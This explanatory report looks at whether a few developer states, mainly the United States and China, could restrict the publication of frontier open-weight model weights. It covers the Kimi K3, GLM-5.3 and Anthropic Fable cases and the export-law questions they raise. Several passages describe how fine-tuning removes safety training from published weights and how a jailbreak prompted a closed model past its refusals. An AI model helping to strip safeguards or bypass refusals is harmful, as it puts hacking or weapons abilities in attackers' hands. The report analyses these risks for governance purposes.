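# Restricting AI model release in a few developer states instead of by universal agreement

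## What does restricting a model's release mean?

A developer releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model by letting people outside the company use it. The two main ways to do this are to run the model on the developer's own computers and offer it as a service, or to publish the model itself as a file that anyone may download and run. A release restriction is a binding rule under which a state can forbid, delay or set conditions on publishing that file.

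Governments are interested in such rules because the strongest models can help users find and exploit flaws in software, and may eventually help with biological weapons. A universal agreement, meaning a treaty that binds all or nearly all states, could keep those abilities from spreading. Another proposal needs far fewer signatures because it relies on the developer states, which are those with legal authority over a company able to train a model at or near the frontier (the level of the strongest existing models). At present, these states are mainly the United States and China.

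### Weights and who holds them

A chatbot produces its answers through a very long calculation, which has a fixed form but contains an enormous number of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the calculation gives good answers, so they contain whatever the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). The file takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), a little over half a byte per weight, and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying a leading model costs next to nothing, while training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars by the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts.

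The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, while anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term is loose because few developers also publish the training data and training code. Without these, a downloader can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. Some developers keep a closed model entirely to themselves, while others offer it through a chat application or an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. A few also let customers adjust the model through the API. What matters to a regulator is that the weights stay on machines the developer controls in all these cases.

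With a closed model, every request passes through the provider's machines. Staff can log requests, filter inputs and outputs, and look for patterns of abuse. They still miss some abuse, because a user can break a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and a provider seldom knows what a customer does with an answer. They cannot monitor copies of an open-weight model that other people run on other computers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) suggest watching for abuse of hosted services as a clue to what people do with downloaded copies, but they concede that this still leaves a gap in monitoring.

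A service provider can also suspend a customer or take the whole model offline. Once a developer has published the model file, its nearest substitute for these powers is the file's licence, which it can enforce only against people it can identify and sue. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to allegations that Chinese military users adopted models from the American company Meta although Meta's licence prohibited such use.

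Publishing a model's weights weakens both kinds of safeguard. The first is filters that run alongside the model, which anyone with the weights can leave out. The second is training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Removing it takes fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid the safety training, and other work in which the model itself supplied the examples when prompted. Not every user needs the skill to do this, because one competent team can strip the refusals and upload the result for everyone else. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of such altered copies followed OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Users also find prompts that get round a closed model's refusals, but the provider can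 respond with a correction that reaches every user at once. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says in its assessment of the Z.ai model GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

Publication is also irreversible. Websites that host models can delete a file, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it, run it and post it elsewhere. The developer can release a safer version but cannot make people switch to it. A closed model can still be published later, so a regulator who is unsure about a model keeps both options open by waiting.

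Delaying the release of a model's weights also delays the benefits. Open weights let outside researchers examine a model directly, let a hospital use it while keeping patient records on its own computers, and let defenders adapt it to their own software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says such benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

### The stages at which a state can act

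A rule on publication is one of several that a state might make over the life of a model.

| Stage | What a state could do | Does a release restriction govern it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Require notice of large training runs; require developers to remove hazardous data | No |
| Internal use | Set security standards against theft; limit what staff may do with the model | No |
| Service access | Require identity checks, filters and monitoring; order a suspension | No |
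| Publication of weights | Forbid it, delay it or attach conditions | Yes |
| Hosting and use | Order websites to delete copies; regulate companies that run the model; punish misuse | No |

Safeguards applied during training can still work after a model's weights are published. If developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, the model has no knowledge of it for later users to reactivate. Tse and colleagues count this filtering among the most durable defences available for open-weight models. It is incomplete, because users can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

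A pure release restriction is narrow, as the rows marked "No" show. A company may still train a dangerous model, use it in-house and sell access to it. Internal use can be considerable. Moonshot reports that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising the low-level code that runs on its chips. A state needs other rules to address services with poor filters or a developer's use of its own model.

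### Forms of restriction

The bluntest restriction is a ban on publishing models above some level of danger. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a version proposed by the Chinese scholar Huang Li, a "negative list" that would bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone learn how to synthesise the components of a biological or chemical weapon, or that could help find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the vulnerability clause would cover a great many models, since any good programming model can find some vulnerabilities. A workable ban therefore needs a danger threshold and someone to measure whether models exceed it.

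Under a licensing system, an official decides case by case whether a developer may release a model. A filing requirement may involve similar paperwork, but it doesn't give the regulator the power to refuse. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed something close to licensing in May 2026, at a roundtable held by a court within China's Supreme People's Court. Under the proposal, developers of ordinary open models would only file papers with the regulator. Frontier models would go through a security assessment and face export controls, and core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay unpublished.

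A waiting period postpones publication for a fixed time or until the developer has met some condition. Z.ai imposed one on itself in August 2026. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company presented its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4, against 24.4 for the previous version. Selected security partners examined the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access to its service and released the weights on 28 August. Because waiting doesn't change the weights, its value depends on what testers and defenders do in the meantime, and two weeks is not long for repairing software. A binding rule would at least prevent the developer from choosing the length of the wait.

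Tiered access gives some groups more access to a model than others. For example, vetted researchers might receive the weights while everyone else uses the model through a service. This keeps some of the benefits of openness, but it is less secure than tiered access to a service alone, because every recipient can copy the weights and one careless recipient could leak them.

The remaining form is a safety test that a model must pass before publication. The test should cover modified versions of the model as well as the one the developer built. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment must cover harm after malicious fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues likewise want testers to attack the weights and measure how much dangerous ability they can draw out. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. In July 2025 it delayed publication for more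 safety testing, trained the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it posed no substantially greater danger than models already in circulation. OpenAI was testing its own model, though, and a state's test would need an examiner other than the developer. Comparing each new model with existing ones is also a weak safeguard, because a long series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, can pass every test and still add up to a large increase in risk.

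These forms combine easily. Tse and colleagues sort models into zones: models whose risk stays broadly acceptable even after tampering are published in full, a middle group gets a restricted or staged release, and models that cross a defined red line are suspended. The scheme is voluntary for developers, but it would become a release restriction if a state wrote it into law and could overrule a developer's own judgment.

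### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and made it available to customers the same day through its apps and an API. It promised to release the weights by 27 July and uploaded them on that date.

Before 16 July, Moonshot still controlled the model, and China was the state with authority over the company. With suitable legal powers, a Chinese regulator could have required Moonshot to give notice of the training run, remove hacking material from the training data, or have the model tested before any outsider used it. Only the test could have restricted release, and only if failing it would have blocked the upload.

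During the eleven days that followed, Moonshot could still turn the service off. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of the launch because demand had overwhelmed its computers. It could have done the same for safety reasons. The coming upload was public knowledge. On 18 July, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) already described K3 as an open-source model. About two days before the deadline, the model's page on a file-sharing site, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), still showed a countdown and no weights.

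Foreign governments also used the interval. On 23 July, four days before the upload, the British and American state testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that K3 fell well short of the leading American closed models at cyberattack tasks but did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in that field. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The two governments therefore had a fair idea of what the model could do before the upload, but they had no authority over the company.

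A Chinese regulator enforcing a release restriction could have delayed the release further, limited the weights to vetted laboratories or refused permission. It could also have demanded the weights and tested what fine-tuning would bring out. But Moonshot was already preparing the launch with outside hosting companies, so the regulator would have needed to ask whether any of them had a copy.

After 27 July, China could still order Moonshot to delete the upload or close its own service, but it could not recover the copies. On the day of the upload, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. A day later, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported on an argument in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should ban Chinese open models, which would be control at the stage of hosting and use. Control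 at that stage is possible because K3 is far too large for a home computer, so most people would need a hosting company to use it. Moonshot AI recommended running it on 64 or more specialised chips. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing models of this size therefore changes little, as most people lack the machines. This argument is fair for individuals running the model themselves, but weaker for customers of a hosting company, which decides for itself what filters to apply.

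K3 had already been trained, but its successor had not. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the training material before publishing any weights. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent and a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5 per cent, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The filtered model still outscored K3, whose weights had been public for three months.

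An agreement on publication has to include only the states whose developers can train such a model, because those developers decide who receives the file until it is uploaded. After an upload, people in almost every state may soon be able to keep a copy and run it, and an agreement on hosting and use has to include all of those states.

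## Why might a few states be enough?

If only the states with capable developers join an agreement, most of the world's governments can still permit what it forbids. The usual objection is that the forbidden activity will then move to a country outside the agreement.

### The case for near-universal membership

A safe haven is a state outside an agreement where the restricted activity can continue. Companies easily found safe havens when the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods. Between 2017 and 2024, China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept rising because companies shifted their sourcing to Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Charlie Andrade, a politics student at the University of Kansas, describes this in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a prize essay that the University of California San Diego published in 2026.

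In AI, the objection is usually about development. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and its staff have drafted a treaty to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. In a separate post, MIRI presents the case against a partial agreement and then responds to it.

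One careless project in a country outside the agreement could build a superintelligence and make everyone else's restraint worthless. Governments can foresee this, so they hesitate to join for fear of giving up a lead to a less careful rival. Few people know how to advance the frontier, so a handful of researchers who emigrate could transform a foreign programme. Companies can move sensitive work to a country with no inspectors. Firms lobby their governments not to join because they would lose business to outside firms that don't pay the compliance costs. Members must also monitor every outsider, which is hardest at the start, when few members share the work.

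A partial agreement may also be fragile. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a cap on training signed by the NATO countries and China, but not by some states with much smaller AI capacity. In the scenario Finke considers representative of a withdrawal, an outsider acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. Finke recommends requiring only four months' notice to leave, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. On those numbers, an agreement among more than thirty countries could lose its purpose in less than a year.

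The objection looks even stronger for publication. A rogue training project needs chips and staff for months, while publishing a finished model takes one upload. If a single country allows it, the file reaches users in signatories and non-signatories alike. Signatories would lose users and research without gaining any protection.

In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan urges the United States and China to coordinate against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. Zheng Lefeng replies in the same collection, which the Brookings Institution published from an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Zheng accepts that cooperation between the two countries is necessary but calls it "far from sufficient". Nuclear controls worked partly because bomb material is scarce and governments could guard it. AI has low entry costs, is easy to copy and is already in commercial use everywhere,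 so a malicious group can look for whichever country has the weakest rules. On this view, an agreement should resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has joined. MIRI wants its own treaty to eventually reach at least that level of adherence.

### The argument for a small agreement

A country can become a tax haven by passing a law. To become a haven for the release of dangerous models it also needs somebody with a dangerous model to release. The argument for a small agreement starts from that difference, and different authors have supplied its parts:

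1. Only a few states host developers able to train models at the level that worries governments.
2. Most other people and organisations that hold such a model got it by downloading it and could not have trained it.
3. A rule that stops publication at the source therefore limits what users can download in every country, including countries that signed nothing.
4. The developer states share an interest in keeping these models away from criminals and terrorists, even while they compete with each other.
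5. A few governments can reach an agreement, and revise it, more easily than nearly two hundred can.

Chan writes that American and Chinese laboratories develop and operate the vast majority of the top models, and that the most powerful computing clusters are in the same two countries. Andrade estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations across both countries have the chips and weights at the true frontier. Tariffs and export controls had to discipline some 50,000 exporters, whereas a rule on frontier AI would need the cooperation of about twenty laboratories "whose chief executives can be summoned by name". But Andrade counts organisations only in the United States and China, so the count doesn't show how many exist elsewhere, and Chan's "vast majority" allows for a few exceptions. Those exceptions matter more here than they might in trade policy, because a single publisher can undo a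 release restriction.

There is good evidence that ordinary users can download models from other countries. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026), Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out that open-weight models cross borders through channels nobody can fully monitor. China blocks Hugging Face, yet 41 per cent of the models downloaded from the site come from Chinese companies. People in Brazil or Kenya can run a Chinese model without having a domestic AI industry.

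Better-resourced groups have more options. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different actors would take to find a substitute for a model that its developer withholds. An intelligence agency or a well-funded criminal organisation might steal the weights, distil the model (train another on its outputs), buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign competitor to publish something similar. Opportunistic attackers usually have none of these options, so publication gives them nearly the whole capability at once. The premise about downloading is therefore much more likely to hold for the many people with little money or skill than for the few with plenty of both. A release restriction would mainly reduce the number of attackers, and would do less to stop the most capable ones.

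Where most users depend on downloading a model, it matters whether a rule applies to the developer or to the user. A rule on the developer needs no cooperation from the user's government. During the July 2026 debate over an American ban on Chinese open models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that stopping American companies from using them would do nothing about misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. National rules of that sort could also have side effects, and NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of a US government report on open models, warned that inconsistent approaches might split the internet into separate digital zones.

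Amodei prefers mandatory testing before release and says it would have to be global, "which means even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". On the few-states argument, Iceland and Peru would not have to sign, provided nobody there can train a model that would need testing. Zheng's point about copying applies only once somebody has published a model. But Zheng is right that the public can already use powerful models cheaply as online services. Chan recommends common safeguards for those services to prevent what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which attackers seek out the least restrictive system in either country.

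Members would also give up less under a limit on release than under a halt to development. Under a halt, members stop advancing while outsiders catch up, which is why MIRI and Finke both worry about states that stay out. A release restriction still allows training and paid access, so a government need not give up its technical lead. Members would still lose business, though, and some would lose more than others. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, observe that almost all Chinese models are open and that Chinese developers chose openness to get their models widely used at home and abroad. If they stopped publishing models, a company in a non-member state that continued could take some of those users.

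### The shared interest and the size of the table

The idea that rivals might jointly guard a technology is older than AI. *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an essay on Henry Kissinger's website, recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union, as nuclear "duopolists", both wanted to stop nuclear technology from spreading quickly to other states that could threaten them. According to The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that the "two AI superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting hold of AI models.

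Writers who disagree about much else accept that the United States and China share this interest. Chan argues that a terrorist group could use AI to attack either country's infrastructure, and Zheng describes the two countries' perceptions of the threat as "highly overlapping". McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, is far more hostile to Beijing in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, but still writes that both countries have an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities, because a biological weapon could devastate either of them.

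But McGuire thinks China cares more about catching up with the United States than about terrorists with AI models, and doubts that it would accept or honour a serious limit. A shared interest makes an agreement possible, but each side may still value something else more. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings collection, supports cooperation on specific high-risk uses but warns that broad limits on the spread of capabilities could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Qi might accept a narrow release restriction but would not accept a ban on publishing all strong models.

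Talks between the United States and China had made limited progress by autumn 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander had suggested in July that release restrictions might eventually be added to the agenda, but only after smaller exchanges had rebuilt some trust.

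Simple arithmetic gives some support to the claim that small agreements are easier to reach. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, discuss situations in which any one member of a group can spoil a joint project, such as a treaty that takes effect only after every signatory ratifies it. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a 1 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the rest, the probability that all of them would accept would be about 14 per cent. For two states, it would be 98 per cent. Real treaties seldom need every state's acceptance to take effect, but any state that refuses is a possible safe haven.

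Small groups can also respond quickly when the technology changes, and governments have formed such groups before to control nuclear and missile exports. But each member matters more in a small group, since an agreement between two parties ends if either one leaves.

A small group of states should find it easier to trust each other because a developer can't publish a model to the world in secret. Loke and Casper note that researchers anywhere can inspect open weights and check whether a model meets a standard, without special access to another country's facilities. An open breach of a release restriction would therefore be easy to spot. Detection comes too late to recover the model, but the prospect of it can still deter a government from breaking the agreement.

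### One publication is enough

Keeping a model's weights from spreading is a weakest-link problem, meaning that the worst performer determines the outcome for everyone. If nine of ten developers with equally capable models withhold their weights and the tenth publishes, attackers can download the tenth's model, and the others' restraint no longer protects anyone from that level of capability.

The difficulty remains even when everyone means well. Bostrom and colleagues consider a group whose members all want the best for the world but judge separately, and with some error, whether a step would do good. When the step is in fact harmful, the member who most overestimates its value is the one who takes it. In one of their examples, each member has roughly a one in six chance of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, so in a group of only four, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about half.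 The mistake is worse when nobody can reverse it, as with published model weights.

Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it, though none of those governments had changed its policy. AI weights are harder to reconstruct than a design principle because a newcomer has to pay for a training run, but the protection lasts only as long as reconstructing them remains difficult.

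Suppose each developer has a probability *p* of publishing a dangerous model in a given year. If *n* developers decide independently each year for *t* years, the chance that none of them publishes one is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). The table uses *p* = 5 per cent, chosen purely for illustration.

| Number of developers | Chance of no release after one year | Chance of no release after three years |
|---|---|---|
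| 3 | 86% | 63% |
| 10 | 60% | 21% |
| 24 | 29% | 2% |

The last row matches Andrade's two dozen organisations. Even if each had a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a release in any given year, containment would almost certainly fail within three years. For ten developers to have a 90 per cent chance of getting through three years without a release, each would need a yearly release probability of about a third of one per cent. Voluntary restraint is unlikely to be that dependable, particularly among companies whose business is publishing models.

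The calculation assumes that every developer decides independently, but a binding state rule covers all of that state's developers at once. Suppose two states each have a 5 per cent chance per year of abandoning their rule or failing to enforce it, and no developer publishes while the rules hold. The chance of no release is then 90 per cent after one year and 74 per cent after three, whether the two states host three developers or twenty-four. The risk of a release therefore grows with the number of states rather than the number of developers, which is the best mathematical argument for acting through governments instead of relying on each company to hold back.

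The two states' decisions may also be linked. If one government lifted its rule, companies in the other state would demand the same freedom. This link raises the chance of a year without any release if each state's risk stays at 5 per cent, because the failures tend to fall in the same years. With perfectly linked decisions, the figures would be 95 and 86 per cent. But a war, or a discovery that makes training much cheaper, could raise the risk in every country at once, and 5 per cent would then be too low an estimate.

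If a third state has no rule and one capable developer with an even chance of publishing each year, the chance of no release drops to 45 per cent after one year and 9 per cent after three. Perfect enforcement by the first two states would raise those figures only to 50 and 12.5 per cent. The safe-haven objection is therefore correct whenever such a developer exists. States without a capable developer add no risk in this calculation, even if they permit every release.

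The effect of an outsider's release also depends on how good its model is. Publishing a model makes only that model's abilities available, and these may fall well short of the frontier, as Kimi K3's did at cyberattack tasks. An outsider two years behind the frontier can't release today's most dangerous capability, though it may do so in two years. A restriction could therefore fail for older capabilities and still work for newer ones.

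Publication is also only one of the routes by which an attacker can get a substitute. Commey's model treats the routes open to one actor as independent and adds their rates. Its baseline combined rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, or an average wait of just over a year. If foreign publication made up 0.60 of that rate (an invented share) and an agreement removed it, the remaining 0.35 would mean an average wait of nearly three years. If publication made up only 0.10, removing it would lengthen the wait by about six weeks.

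### The conditions

For a small agreement to work, every state with a developer above the danger threshold has to join it or apply a similar rule on its own. The number of such states must also stay low for as long as the members want the protection to last, even as the cost of training a given model falls. Each member needs the legal power to stop all its developers from publishing, and must keep using it even when its companies lose customers or its rival seems to be cheating. Theft, leaks and distillation must be slow or difficult enough that blocking downloads makes a real difference to most attackers. The members also have to agree on what counts as too dangerous, and test models for it, before developers upload them.

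## What can the United States and China now stop their developers from releasing?

An agreement among a few developer states works only if each government can stop its own companies from publishing weights. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both intervened in AI model releases, in nearly opposite ways. American officials took two closed models offline and delayed a third, but left open-weight models alone. Chinese officials drafted export rules that cover publishing large models' weights, but promised to approve publication almost automatically and left foreigners free to use Chinese models online.

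### The American diffusion rule

Congress has given the president no explicit power over the release of AI models, so officials have turned to export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.

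In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration used this law to issue the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also contained the first American export controls on weights. These applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a count regulators use as a rough proxy for a model's abilities. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, the rule would have barred developers from exporting such weights to countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the most trusted group of countries could have stored them, in data centres that met strict security standards.

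The rule exempted open-weight models, so a developer that could not have given its closed weights to a Brazilian company could have posted the same file online for everyone in Brazil to download. The rule would have protected American companies' secrets from foreign governments and competitors, but it would not have stopped a company from publishing its own.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before the rule was due to take effect. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. Cheung and Wang, writing in August 2026, found that no replacement had appeared.

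### Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order telling officials to draft a voluntary framework for working with frontier developers. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as noted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington.

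Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Online services seldom know their users' citizenship, and Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* collects the reasons officials gave reporters. They had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. They then learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its refusals, and believed it could give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. One official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. Commerce lifted the order on 1 July, after 19 days. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's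 *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from a Shenzhen city agency, listed the withdrawal among the week's main American measures.

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while the order against Anthropic was still in force. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whom it had identified to the government. The company said officials had requested this limit, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The request was not an order, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products overnight. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

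The Center for American Progress concludes that the administration now runs a de facto licensing system, since officials decide which models may launch, when, and who gets early access. Transformer agrees and calls it the worst version of such a system. Officials had no formal test or agreed danger threshold and were already in a dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether safety or hostility had prompted Commerce's order. The Center concedes that another administration might have taken the same action against Mythos. The executive order's disclaimer didn't stop Commerce, because it limited only what that order authorised and Commerce was using the older export statute.

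These episodes are good evidence that the American government can take a closed model out of use within hours, but much weaker evidence that it could contain an open-weight one. Commerce acted after Fable had reached the public, and this still worked because Anthropic controlled every copy. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch, the same letter would have come too late to contain them.

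### Is using a model an export?

Commerce gave its order in an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis.

In the letter, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreign nationals of every country, and Commerce did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. Commerce also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That section seems to fit better, but it still applies only if there is an export.

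Sending a model's weights to another country is an ordinary export. The regulations also cover "deemed exports," the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States. But a person who types a question into Fable and reads the reply never receives the weights or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

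Commerce could reply that access to Fable is equivalent to release because a competitor can distil it, training its own model on Fable's answers. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distilling Fable should not make its answers a controlled release.

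The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop an item the regulations already cover. That theory might apply to some answers about weapons, but Commerce's letter named the two models and mentioned no particular outputs. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order eight days later, so a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

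Giving a foreigner access to a model's weights probably is a release of technology, as the essay notes, so BIS has a stronger legal basis for stopping a private transfer of weights than for stopping foreigners from using a chatbot. But section 734.7 of the regulations excludes widely disseminated software. The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, whom Cheung and Wang cite, conclude that uploading weights to Hugging Face counts as publishing them under American law. On that reading, a developer needs a licence to send weights privately to a foreign company but not to post them publicly.

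Commerce could try sending an "is informed" letter before the upload, while the weights are still secret and the exemption does not yet apply. Since anyone abroad can download a public file, a ban on exporting the weights would in practice be a ban on publishing them. The order against Anthropic did not test this theory, because the company was only selling access to its models.

A developer could challenge such a letter under the First Amendment, which protects publishing as well as speaking. American courts are particularly suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. It is unclear how far this protects a file of several trillion numbers. Researchers study and exchange weights, but nobody reads them like a book, and a government lawyer would probably compare them to a machine that anyone can switch on. According to the essay, the exemption for published material already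 reflects free-speech values, so it would be risky for Commerce to argue that the exemption doesn't apply.

The Treasury has also used emergency economic powers to impose sanctions that restrict some cloud services to Russia, so those powers may cover online access to a model more easily than export law does. But the Berman Amendment bars the president from using them to control "informational materials", and Legion Legaltech argued that this protects Fable and its answers. The same argument would apply at least as naturally to weights that a developer wanted to release publicly.

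Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by passing a law, though the law would still have to comply with the First Amendment. The Center for American Progress wants a law that lets the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The Center would apply the same safeguards to actions against open-weight models. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

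### The August framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August 2026 but decided not to publish it, so what outsiders know comes mainly from journalists. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* adds that the review concerns hacking ability and covers only "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. The meaning of "state-of-the-art" is not public.

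Both outlets report that the framework leaves out open-weight models. Tech Brew suggests that a safety review would do little for them because anyone can remove the safeguards after downloading the file. That is a reason to distrust tests of the safeguards, but not a good reason to skip testing altogether, because a published model can't be recalled. Tech Brew thinks the more likely motive is to encourage American companies to publish more models.

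Axios describes a slightly narrower exclusion, under which nothing in the text should be interpreted as restricting open models "once they've been released". An American company could therefore presumably volunteer an open-weight model for review before uploading it. Nothing in the reported text requires the company to do so, or lets officials delay the upload if they dislike the results.

Axios also lists measures that officials have considered against Chinese models, such as making American hosting companies accept liability for security breaches. These measures would restrict hosting and use. They could change what Americans run on their servers, but they would not stop any developer, American or Chinese, from publishing a model.

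### Chinese proposals before October

Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks covered models that the companies had not yet released, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Cheung and Wang add that the Ministry of Commerce convened the companies, and that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

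Legal scholars had already proposed regulating in tiers, most clearly Chen Bing, who set out three in May. Even for the top tier, core national-security technology, Chen allowed an exception under which developers might open it in a limited way within a strictly controlled group. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of a model AI law, also favours tiers, as do several other prominent scholars. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea to a general audience.

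None of this was law, since the model law is an expert draft that its authors offered as a reference for future legislation. China's legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, notes that no official draft of a comprehensive AI law has appeared.

### Announcement No. 48

China took its most concrete step on 16 October 2026, when its commerce and science ministries proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries invited comments until 15 November. 新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua, published the official text in *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026).

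The catalogue has two levels. Companies may not export a prohibited technology at all, while they may export a restricted one with a licence. The main proposals for AI models and agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) are these:

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited |
| Models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Restricted |
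| Models that meet any one of three tests of size or rank | Restricted |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| Other agents above set performance levels | Restricted |

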